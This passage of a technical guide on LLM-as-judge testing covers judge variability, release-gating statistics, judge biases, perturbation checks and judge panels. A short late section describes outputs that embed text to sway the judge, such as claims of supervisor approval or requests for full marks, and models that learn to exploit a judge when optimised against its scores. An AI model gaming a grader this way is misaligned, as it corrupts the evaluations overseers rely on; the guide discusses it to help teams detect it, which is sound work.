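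Yagubyan's best-known result is that reaching a stable majority takes 11 trials on average. Those trials were choices between two responses, so the result isn't a recommendation for how often to repeat a G-Eval score, and it matches the 11 judgings calculated above only by coincidence. On average, 13.6% of trials went against the majority choice for their pair. A single trial agreed with the majority of all 50 trials 86.6% of the time. Reaching 90% agreement took about 3 trials, and reaching 95% took 11.

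Those averages combine two very different groups of tasks. On 14 tasks, the judges were nearly always consistent, and 3 trials were enough for 95%. On the other 15, it took 15 trials to reach 90%, and even 50 weren't enough for 95%. Yagubyan deliberately paired responses of similar quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4, so ordinary comparisons should be easier. The order of the responses also changed at random between trials, so some of the disagreement may come from a preference for one position, which doesn't affect tests that score one output at a time.

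Lowering the temperature to zero reduced the disagreement from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Teams that can set the temperature should still measure the remaining variation.

Dalerci and colleagues also found that much of this variation cancels out over a whole suite, with 95% confidence intervals for the average scores only 0.009 to 0.021 wide. Independent errors would produce roughly this width. If each output's score has an error of 0.05, the average of 200 has an error of 0.05/√200, or 0.0035, which gives an interval about 0.014 wide. Rerunning a suite of that size to get a steadier average is mostly a waste of money, though single verdicts near the threshold may still flip.

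When three judge models from different companies scored the same 200 outputs, the standard deviation between judges was 0.100 to 0.221, two to four times the variation within one judge. Repeated runs of a single judge can't detect these differences between judges.

### From one test to a release decision

A release usually depends on many tests, so small error rates add up. If each of 100 tests has a 2% chance of failing a good reply, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. To bring that down to 5%, each test's false-fail rate would have to be about 0.05%. A team that blocks a release whenever any test fails will therefore spend much of its time investigating good replies.

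One alternative is to require a minimum pass rate. Suppose the shop wants at least 90% of replies to pass. It shouldn't just compare the result with 90%, because 91 passes out of 100 could easily come from an assistant whose true rate is 87%. It can instead require the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to reach 90%, which takes an observed pass rate of about

0.90 + 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10/n)

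With 100 tests, the whole interval is above 90% only if at least 96 pass. It is entirely below 90% if 84 or fewer pass, and anything from 85 to 95 is inconclusive. An assistant with a true pass rate of 95% would reach 96 passes only 44% of the time, so the rule would block it more often than not. With 400 tests, it would need 372 passes, which it would reach about 97% of the time. These are the judge's pass rates, so they still need the correction for the judge's errors.

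Another option is to run the old and new versions on the same questions and count the verdicts that changed. Suppose 92 of 100 questions pass with the old version and 88 with the new one, because five newly fail and one newly passes. If b of n questions newly fail and c newly pass, the standard error of the change in pass rate is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n, or 2.4 percentage points here. The 95% interval for the change is about −8.7 to +0.7 points. Treating the two sets of results as unrelated would give a wider interval, −12.3 to +4.3, because differences in difficulty between questions would count as noise.

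The narrower interval still includes zero, but that doesn't show that the new version is as good as the old one. If the shop will accept a drop of up to 5 points, it should require the whole interval to stay above −5, and this result doesn't meet that standard. If the shop compares each version only with the last, ten releases could each lose one point and still pass. A minimum pass rate prevents this slow decline.

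The table compares the rules on an illustrative suite of 100 questions with one output each. Each acceptable output has a 2% chance of a false fail. In the last column, the new version gets three questions wrong, and the judge always fails those.

| The team blocks a release if | Chance of blocking an unchanged assistant | Chance of blocking the version with three new errors |
|---|---|---|
| Any test fails | 87% | 100% |
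| Fewer than 96 tests pass | 5% | 58% |
| Significantly more tests newly fail than newly pass | under 1% | about 6% |
| Any test fails at least two of three judgings | 8% | 100% |

Under the last rule, the judge scores only the failed outputs twice more, which adds about four calls to an ordinary run. The rule works so well here because the example assumes false fails are random. If the judge fails the same good reply every time, someone has to correct the evaluation steps or the reference answer. The rule also doesn't recheck bad replies that passed by luck, so a cautious team would rejudge narrow passes too.

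The paired test does badly in this example because three errors are too few to be statistically significant. It is more useful for detecting gradual changes, particularly when the team compares scores rather than verdicts. The shop might reasonably choose a small set of questions where a wrong answer is serious, such as those about return limits, and block a release if any of them has a confirmed failure. It could use a minimum pass rate for everything else. A pass rate alone gives a 60-day answer the same weight as a reply that is only too short.

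### Running the tests automatically

Many teams use continuous integration, where a server runs their tests whenever a developer submits a change. DeepEval's *Unit Testing in CI/CD* explains how to do this with pytest, Python's usual testing tool. By default, the test raises an error and the build fails if any metric falls below its threshold. DeepEval's separate `evaluate()` function collects the results without failing the build, so a team can apply its own pass-rate rule. In Langfuse's *Experiments in CI/CD*, developers write a script that raises a regression error when a score violates a threshold, and the same script could check a confidence interval.

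A flaky test both passes and fails on the same version of the code. According to pytest's *Flaky tests*, developers who can't rely on a failure may stop trusting the results and overlook real failures. DeepEval has let developers mark test cases and metrics as flaky since August 2026, according to its 2026 changelog. When a test case marked flaky fails, DeepEval prints a warning instead of stopping the build. A metric marked flaky still reports its score and verdict, but its failure never fails the test case. The reports count flaky results separately.

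Marking a test as flaky makes all its failures advisory, however bad they are, so a 60-day answer that scores 0.1 would no longer block the release. Marking a metric as flaky has a wider effect, because failures on that metric then stop blocking the release in every test case that uses it.

Before using the setting, the developers should save the output that failed and judge it again several times. If the verdict changes, the variation comes from the judge, and more judgings or clearer evaluation steps may fix it. If the saved output fails every time but new outputs sometimes pass, the assistant itself is inconsistent, and marking the test as flaky would hide a real fault.

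DeepEval's *Flags and Configs* lists an `-r` flag that reruns each test case a chosen number of times. If the test calls the assistant, as it does in DeepEval's examples, each rerun should produce a new output as well as a new score, so differences in the scores can come from either the assistant or the judge. Scoring the same saved output each time isolates the judge's variation. The `-c` flag reuses earlier results, but DeepEval ignores it when a developer asks for repeats. That is sensible, because reusing one saved score five times would make the judge look perfectly consistent.

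For paired comparisons on Confident AI's platform, a team can mark a run as official to make it the baseline for later runs. The baseline's saved scores may come from an older judge or an older release of DeepEval. Version 4.3.3, for example, corrected how DeepEval weights scores that a model writes as two tokens, such as 10. After a change like that, the team should rescore the baseline's saved outputs before comparing runs.

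Repeats multiply the cost of all this. Suppose each reply and each judging costs one cent, and the suite has 100 questions with five outputs each. The costs per run are illustrative:

| Plan | Replies | Judgings | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge every output once | 500 | 500 | $10 |
| Judge every output 11 times | 500 | 5,500 | $60 |
| Judge once, then rejudge the closest 10% ten more times | 500 | 1,000 | $15 |

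The third plan provides most of the benefit at 1.5 times the cost of the first. But at 30 code changes a day, even $10 a run comes to $300 a day, so it is probably better to run a small set of important questions on each change and the full suite overnight.

### MagicSchool's false alarms

MagicSchool's judge models check samples of its products' output and send failures to analysts, who decide whether the product needs changing. Over six months, the judges ran 2.5 million evaluations and reported 140,000 failures. A second judge model re-examined those failures and did not confirm 94% of them. An upgrade to one judge model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, and analysts spent time establishing that the product hadn't changed.

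Rohlfs and colleagues, in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, describe three changes to the 21 judges. The team chose Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 or Haiku 4.5 for each judge. It also set up panels for 16 of them, in which the same model judges an output up to three, four or five times and flags it only if it fails every time. The panel stops at the first pass, so an acceptable output usually needs only one call. Outputs with split verdicts go into a separate record instead of the main queue.

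The last change softened the criteria, mainly by requiring a failure to be unambiguous, to dominate the response, or to show in the response as a whole rather than in one list item. The judge for excessive praise used to fail any response with three strong compliments in a short span, including warm feedback that also corrected the student's work. It now fails a response only if there are at least five, and the praise is obvious on a careful first reading and crowds out the teaching.

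The team tested both set-ups on 2,482 invented cases designed to be difficult:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Correct flags | 24 | 43 |
| Share of flags that were correct | 0.6% | 49% |
| False flags | 3,978 | 45 |

The improvement is large enough to be credible despite some doubts about the exact numbers. The team adjusted the judges on these same cases, so results on new cases may be worse. The team also checked the earlier flags partly with fixed rules and the later ones entirely by hand. The paper is inconsistent about 20 flags for incomplete answers, which are listed as false in the main text and as correct in a table note. The main text is probably right, because two other judges account for 30 correct flags, and adding these 20 would exceed the total of 43.

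The original precision was so low because failures were rare, which also caused most of Judge A's false alarms in the earlier example. If a share π of outputs are failures, and a judge catches a share c of them and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, the share of its flags that are correct is

πc / (πc + (1 − π)f)

The share of flagged outputs that are real failures depends on how common failures are. If a judge catches every failure and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable outputs, that share is 92% when one output in ten is a failure, but only 9% when one in a thousand is. MagicSchool's 21 judges gave about 52,000 verdicts on the test cases, and at most a few dozen of the flags were correct, so even a false-flag rate of 0.1% would produce as many false flags as correct ones. The new set-up's false-flag rate was about 0.09%, down from 7.6%.

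MagicSchool's records suggest that the criteria, more than the panels, caused the drop in flags, though the team didn't test each change separately. In an early trial with three of the judges, requiring three fails in a row cut the flags by only about 40%. If those flags had been independent random errors, the panels would have removed nearly all of them, so the judges were mostly repeating the same verdict. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) describes an extreme case where unanimous panels repeated all 31 of their overlapping verdicts but did worse than chance against the true results. At MagicSchool, four of the five judges that still run only once also flagged fewer cases than before. One of them, which checks reading level, went from flagging 11.28% of cases to none.

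The team used 570 invented severe failures to check the judges for leniency. In one, a student mentions self-harm in an essay and the assistant comments only on the writing. The judges' capture rates ranged from 73% to 100% before the changes, and all 21 judges reached 100% afterwards, which is good evidence that the new criteria didn't stop them from catching severe failures.

But the test was easy. The team kept a case only if people and several judge models agreed it was a clear failure, so the set excluded the cases that are hardest to judge. Some judges had as few as 12 cases, and catching all 12 is consistent with a true capture rate as low as 73.5%. The set also leaves out kinds of failure that nobody thought to invent. To estimate what the judges miss, the team would have to label a random sample of passed outputs, preferably with extra ones from the split verdicts.

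Five more judges, which check whether a response follows all its instructions, still flagged between 2% and 21% of cases after the changes. The team now plans to write separate judges for the most important instructions.

Rohlfs and colleagues consider the unanimous rule suitable for a queue of product problems but not for frontline moderation. It would also be a poor choice for the returns test. If the judge fails a subtly wrong reply 80% of the time, all five runs will fail it only 33% of the time, whereas a majority will fail it 94% of the time.

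## Errors that repetition does not remove

Repeated judging averages out random variation in the scores, but not an error that the judge makes every time. To find errors like this, developers have to change one thing at a time, such as the length of the reply, and see whether the score changes when it shouldn't.

| Error | Does it affect a single score? | What the developers might see |
|---|---|---|
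| Preference for length or polish | Yes | Wrong replies start to pass after the assistant becomes chattier |
| Preference for text from the judge's own or a related model | Yes, but less than in comparisons | The pass rate rises when the assistant moves to the judge's model family |
| One quality colouring the score for another | Yes | Scores for tone and accuracy rise and fall together |
| Preference for one position | No, only comparisons | The winner changes when two replies swap places |
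| Facts or reasoning the judge gets wrong | Yes | The same wrong replies pass on every run |

### Length and polish

Longer answers are often more complete, so a judge may have learned to treat length as a sign of quality. The effect varies between models. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used pairs in which one response was longer but no better. On a measure where 0 means no preference, three judges favoured the longer response by 0.24 to 0.44, GPT-4o was nearly neutral at −0.04, and a Claude model favoured the shorter one at −0.12. When the longer response was more complete, every judge chose it at least 88% of the time.

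Weak judges seem to be more easily biased. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) added the same harmless padding to responses and measured the resulting bias, which was 0.547 for a very small Qwen model and about 0.13 for four much stronger MiniMax models.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), a larger study of 21 judges, found almost no correlation between verdicts and differences in length (at most 0.01). It concludes that length bias has become a minor concern under ordinary comparison prompts. That may be too optimistic, because the measure doesn't hold quality constant. A good judge should prefer some longer answers because they contain more, so a correlation this close to zero is hard to interpret. Padding a reply of known quality tests for length bias more directly.

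For a pass-or-fail test, it's best to pad the wrong replies, because a good reply will probably pass with or without the padding. If a wrong reply, such as a 60-day answer, passes only once it opens with warm thanks, the padding has caused a false pass.

### Text from the judge's own model

In the original G-Eval paper, Liu and colleagues tested for this error using an existing set of news articles, each with one summary by a freelance writer and one by GPT-3.5. People had already compared the two summaries of each article, which gave three groups: human summary better, GPT-3.5 summary better, and equally good. G-Eval then scored all the summaries with GPT-4 as the judge.

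The scores partly followed people's preferences, since human-written summaries scored higher in the group where people preferred them than in the other two. But GPT-3.5's summaries had the higher average in all three groups, even where people preferred the human-written ones. The gaps were small, at most a quarter of a point, since the published chart runs only from 3.75 to 4.00.

This shows that G-Eval's averages disagreed with the recorded preferences, but not that it favoured its own kind of text. People's agreement on which summary was better was barely above chance (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.07), so other people would probably have sorted many of the pairs differently. The study also had no summaries from an unrelated model, so its results don't distinguish a preference for GPT's writing from a preference for any fluent machine-written text, or from a correct judgement that GPT-3.5's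 summaries were slightly better. Liu and colleagues called the study preliminary and offered two explanations: good summaries are hard to tell apart, and a model may apply the same idea of quality when it writes and when it judges.

Newer studies have better controls. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight current models answer 620 questions from doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers without knowing who wrote them. For each answer, they compared the rank given by the model that wrote it with the average rank given by the other seven. If the others put an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it puts it third, the bias is +1. The bias averaged +1.22 places, and all eight models favoured their own answers. It persisted without a scoring guide and shrank by only about 0.09 places when the judges saw the models' names.

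Comparing the ranks that different judges give the same answer rules out better writing as the reason a model ranks its own answers higher. However, the study compares the judges only with each other, not with doctors, so it can't show which judge was right. A model may also rank its own answer highly because it treats the same claims as true when it judges as when it writes.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that code can check, such as whether a response contains commas or a program passes a test. For each judge, they divided the rate at which it wrongly passed failed criteria in its own outputs by the same rate for outputs from unrelated models. On programming tasks, this ratio was clearly above 1 for eight of the 12 judges. It was 20 for GPT-5, probably in part because GPT-5 made so few errors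 on other models' code. When tasks were grouped by difficulty, GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups. On simple writing instructions, most judges' ratios were only slightly above 1, and only two were statistically significant.

A judge's bias toward its own output was about as strong when the judge gave one overall score as when it checked separate criteria, and much stronger when it compared two outputs. On a medical benchmark scored out of 100, the bias added more than 4 points to GPT-5's score for itself and nearly 11 to that of the small Gemma 3 4B, while the two Llama judges showed no clear preference for their own answers. These medical benchmark figures are less certain because the reference was a majority vote of other judge models.

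Some earlier results exaggerated how much judges favour their own answers. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) re-tested the methods of four studies. Judges often choose their own inferior answers, but this may be because they find the questions hard, and they might choose any other inferior answer as often. To check, the researchers replaced the judge's own answer with an equally inferior one from another model. On one benchmark, Qwen 2.5 7B gave its own inferior answers a 37.6% chance of winning, only 4.9 percentage points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. With this comparison, about half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant.

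That criticism applies less to the programming results, where Pombal and colleagues compared errors on tasks of similar difficulty. Self-preference therefore looks real for some recent judges, but its size varies too much for a team to apply a standard correction.

This bias may do little harm as long as the shop keeps the same assistant and judge. The labelled replies come from the same assistant as the new ones, so the threshold already accounts for any inflation in the scores. But if the developers move the assistant to the judge's model family, the pass rate could rise even if the replies are no better.

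The shop can check for self-preference by collecting 50 unacceptable replies from each assistant and scoring them all with a judge from each model family. Suppose Judge A passes 10 unacceptable replies from its own family and 5 from the other, while Judge B passes 6 from each. Judge B's results suggest that the two sets are equally hard to judge, so self-preference is a plausible explanation for the gap in Judge A's results. But a difference of 10 against 5 could easily be chance, and the shop would need more unacceptable replies to be sure.

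### One quality colouring another

A well-written reply can get a higher score for accuracy than it deserves. Psychologists call this a halo effect, which people also show. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) found that judges often give similar scores for several qualities even when some are objectively weaker. The effect was clearest in creative writing, which the judges scored with broad descriptions, and weaker in role-playing, where each quality had its own rules for deducting points.

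In the essay audit described earlier, Sunkavalli measured how strongly each judge's scores for separate writing skills were correlated after accounting for the essays' actual quality. For six cheap judges, the median correlation was 0.31 when one call produced all the scores and 0.16 when each score had its own call. On two sets of English essays, the judges' medians were 0.19 and 0.37, while the trained human raters ranged from 0.36 to 0.59. So there is no good evidence that judge models are worse than people at scoring the skills separately.

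*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also scores one criterion at a time by default to avoid halo effects. A team that wants scores for both tone and accuracy should probably do the same, although it takes more calls. Another small drawback may be self-preference, which Pombal and colleagues found to be slightly higher when judges saw one criterion at a time.

Tone can still influence the accuracy score even when accuracy is scored in a separate call. To check for this, the developers can change the reworded answer to "It's past 30 days. No returns." and score its agreement with the reference answer. If the score falls, the judge is penalizing rudeness.

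### The order of two outputs

Order effects matter only if the shop asks a judge to choose between replies, for example from two versions of its assistant.

Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges from nine providers in March and April 2026, collecting about 541,000 judgments on three benchmarks. They showed every pair of responses in both orders and measured order bias as the distance between 50% and the share of comparisons won by the response shown first. The bias was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen's score means that the first response won either 69% or 31% of the time. When they repeated the same comparisons, repeatability was 0.992 for Qwen and 0.988 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a team that checked only repeatability would have missed the order bias in both judges.

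Order effects often grow when the comparison is harder. On MT-Bench, which records people's preferences, swapping the order of the two responses changed 7.7% of Llama 3.3 70B's verdicts. On JudgeBench, where one response is objectively correct, swapping them changed 25.3%.

The judges' rankings also depended on the benchmark, although Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first or second on all three. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth by kappa on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 went from 17th to fifth. Some of that movement means little, because the kappas on MT-Bench all fell between 0.376 and 0.511, so a small difference could move a judge several places. Llama's drop from 0.465 to 0.283 is more serious. A judge can predict fairly well which answer people like but still be poor at identifying the correct one, which is the skill the returns test depends on.

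The researchers used one comparison prompt, tested only English text and switched off the models' built-in reasoning. A judge that reasons first may behave differently.

The usual check for position bias is to run every comparison in both orders and accept a winner only if it wins both times. This can reduce accuracy on difficult pairs. In *Judging the Judges*, swapping positions lowered three models' accuracy by 6.5 to 11.1 percentage points on deliberately misleading examples, perhaps because more pairs ended without a winner. A team could have a person judge those pairs.

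### Facts and reasoning the judge gets wrong

*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites research finding that judges tend to score wrong answers too highly when they have no reference answer. Providing one helps, but the judge may then mark down a correct reply for including something the reference lacks, such as the genuine offer of store credit.

A judge may also disregard the reference answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) took questions with known answers and replaced each reference with a wrong one. The judge had to decide whether an answer matched the reference it was given, so an answer containing the same wrong fact should have passed. The table shows the share of correct verdicts on science questions.

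| Judge | Original reference | Replaced reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen 3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen 3 30B with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

The judge models often rejected answers that matched the replaced reference. The problem almost disappeared when the replacement agreed with what the models had learned in training, so they could do the task but gave that knowledge more weight than the reference. Adding worked examples, detailed instructions and step-by-step reasoning to the prompt didn't solve the problem.

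A small shop's returns policy is unlikely to be in a judge model's training data, so the conflict between what the judge has learned and the reference answer may be weak. It could be stronger for a famous retailer that has just cut its limit from 60 days to 30, because the judge may have learned the old policy. To check whether the judge uses the reference answer, the developers can temporarily change it to say that the shop accepts returns within 60 days and the customer can return the shoes. The 60-day answer should then pass and the reworded answer should fail. If the verdicts don't change, the judge isn't using the reference answer.

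A judge can also score long chains of reasoning too highly. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a judge gave students too many marks for mathematical solutions that looked plausible or reached the right answer. In two of the published examples, it identified the student's main error and still gave too high a score. Score bands that state how many marks to deduct for each error may help in such cases. If the judge can't find the error, it needs a worked solution or a check in code. A quick way to find risky cases is to have the judge model answer the test questions itself and see which ones it gets wrong.

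### Altering outputs to test the judge

Several of these checks alter a reply with a known verdict and score it again, much like the earlier test of new evaluation steps. The Judge Reliability Harness, an open-source tool from the research organisation RAND, automates this. A language model rewrites the outputs, a second model checks the changes, and a person can accept, edit or reject them (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, *Judge Reliability Harness*, 2026).

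Some changes to a response should reverse the judge's verdict, such as a rewrite that breaks the scoring rules. The verdict should stay the same after adding blank lines, spaces or indentation, paraphrasing the response, or changing its length but not its content. The harness also submits identical copies to measure how much the verdict varies when the response is unchanged.

The team tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick as judges. The table shows how often they gave the expected score or verdict, averaged over the four. HarmBench and FORTRESS test whether responses are harmful, and the essays have scores from 1 to 6.

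| Change | Essays | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (identical copies) | 38% | 68% | 83% |
| Layout only | 35–53% | 50–62% | 73–83% |
| Paraphrase | 60% | 72% | 58% |
| Longer | 43% | 77% | 65% |
| Rewritten to reverse the verdict | Not tested | 63% | 50% |

The evidence is weak for Dev and colleagues' conclusion that layout changes do more damage than paraphrasing. On FORTRESS, paraphrasing did more damage. On the essays, even identical copies got the expected score only 38% of the time, so layout can't be the main reason for the low results. Each test also used only about ten examples, and five correct verdicts out of ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 24% to 76%.

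The last row is more worrying for a release test because it suggests the judges missed many changes that should have reversed their verdicts. In a fourth test, the team introduced violations into records of AI agents at work. Three judges caught 14 of 16, and Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet in that test, caught 11. No judge was best at everything, but Llama 4 Maverick did well overall and was by far the cheapest.

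The shop can design its own versions without the harness. *BabelJudge* (2026) uses simple changes that need no language model, such as altering numbers or repeating sentences. Three alterations would cover the main risks in the returns test:

| Alteration | Altered reply | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Change only the number | "Sorry, those are past our 20-day limit, so we can't take them back." | Changes from pass to fail |
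| Pad a wrong reply | "Thank you so much for getting in touch! We accept returns within 60 days of purchase, so after five weeks you can still return the shoes. We're always happy to help!" | Still fails, with a similar score |
| Change only the layout | The reworded answer, split over three lines with extra spaces | Still passes, with a similar score |

An error is hard to catch when the reply's conclusion is still right, because a judge that checks only the conclusion will pass it. Developers should apply each change being tested, such as padding, to many labelled replies and also rescore unaltered copies. Suppose a judge fails 40 wrong replies, then passes 2 of them when it rescores unaltered copies and 9 when it scores padded copies. Padding then seems to account for about 7 of the changed verdicts. If padding changed none of the 40 verdicts, the true rate could still be as high as 7%.

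### Outputs that influence the judge

The judge reads the output in the same prompt as its own instructions, so an output can contain text written to influence the verdict. A reply might include a claim that a supervisor has already approved it, or a request for full marks. The assistant could write such text itself or copy it from a customer's message or a web page.

Putting clear markers around the output and telling the judge to treat everything inside them as material to judge should help, but such text may still influence the judge. The developers can add a sentence of this kind to the 60-day answer and check that the answer still fails. Ordinary code can also flag replies that mention scores or evaluation, which a shop's assistant rarely needs to discuss.

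A system can also learn to exploit a judge without addressing it. Liu and colleagues warn that a model trained to raise its G-Eval score may learn to produce what the judge scores highly instead of meeting the real criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of scoring guides, likewise describes how small judging errors can grow when developers optimise against the scores. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to make this worse, since a model that learns from its own verdicts would get extra reward for its existing habits.

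A team that only edits its prompt can also end up with an inflated score. Suppose the developers try 20 prompts, all with a true pass rate of 90%, on 100 questions each. If the results vary independently, the best prompt will appear to pass about 95% or 96% by luck alone. Testing the winner on new questions removes that advantage. It won't reveal whether the prompt won by making every reply longer and friendlier, because the judge will favor such replies on the new questions too. To check for this, people need to label some of the new replies without seeing the scores. If the judge's pass rate has risen and theirs hasn't, the assistant hasn't improved.

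### When the judge model changes

A newer judge can give different scores to the same outputs without being more accurate. Yang and colleagues compared four sizes of Qwen 3 and four successive MiniMax releases on four sets of human-labelled responses. Of the 18 steps from one model to the next, only two produced a statistically clear improvement, both from the smallest Qwen model to the second smallest. On one benchmark, the largest Qwen model was slightly less accurate than the smallest (76.9% against 77.9%). Accuracy never changed by more than 2.2 percentage points from one MiniMax release to the next.

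Two judges with the same accuracy can give different verdicts. If a new judge corrects 10 of the old judge's mistakes and makes 10 new ones, its accuracy is the same but 20 verdicts change. If the old mistakes were false fails and the new ones are false passes, the shop is worse off.

In Sunkavalli's audit, scores dropped 133 points between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. A team that didn't account for the change of judge would have concluded that its students were getting worse. Adjusting each version's scores with 100 human-scored essays reduced this false decline to almost nothing on average. Another judge, Claude Sonnet 4, became unavailable partway through the study, so a team can't count on having the old version for comparison.

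A sensible routine is:

1. **Fix the version.** Use a dated model name if the provider offers one, since a general name may later point to a different model.
2. **Watch for changes.** Score the same small set of replies regularly, even if nobody has announced an update.
3. **Rescore the labelled set.** When the judge changes, compare the old and new scores reply by reply, and repeat the tests with altered outputs.
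4. **Reset the threshold.** Choose it again from the new scores.
5. **Rescore the last release.** Run its saved outputs through the new judge before comparing them with the next version's.

If the assistant has to change at the same time as the judge, scoring the old and new outputs with both judges will separate the effects of the two changes, provided the old judge is still available.

### Panels of different judges

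Using several judge models sounds like an obvious solution, because one model may catch what another misses. It works only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, comparing their answers with the majority of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

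The majority vote of a panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single judge (71.8%). On two other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong about 9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never be unanimously wrong.

These results slightly understate the value of panels, because people disagree about many of the questions and Kohli identified the best judge from the same answers used to test it. A team with a labelled set can usually tell which judge is best. For a team that can't, a panel is a reasonable choice, since the average judge was right only about 67.5% of the time.

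In Pombal and colleagues' experiments, a panel deciding by majority vote across five model families reduced self-preference without removing it, and was at least as accurate as its members. Panels are therefore most useful for comparing assistants built on different models. Adding members does little to correct errors the judges share, and even a different kind of judge may not help. The subtitle of *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* describes its two kinds of judge as "wrong in the same places".

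The shop can measure the benefit of a second judge before adding it to the test. Suppose two judges each pass 8 of 40 unacceptable replies, and the test requires both to pass a reply. If their errors were independent, only 1 or 2 of the 40 would pass both. If 6 do, the second judge has cut the false-pass rate only from 20% to 15%, while doubling the number of calls and adding its own false fails. The developers would then probably gain more by reading those six replies and correcting the evaluation steps or the source text.
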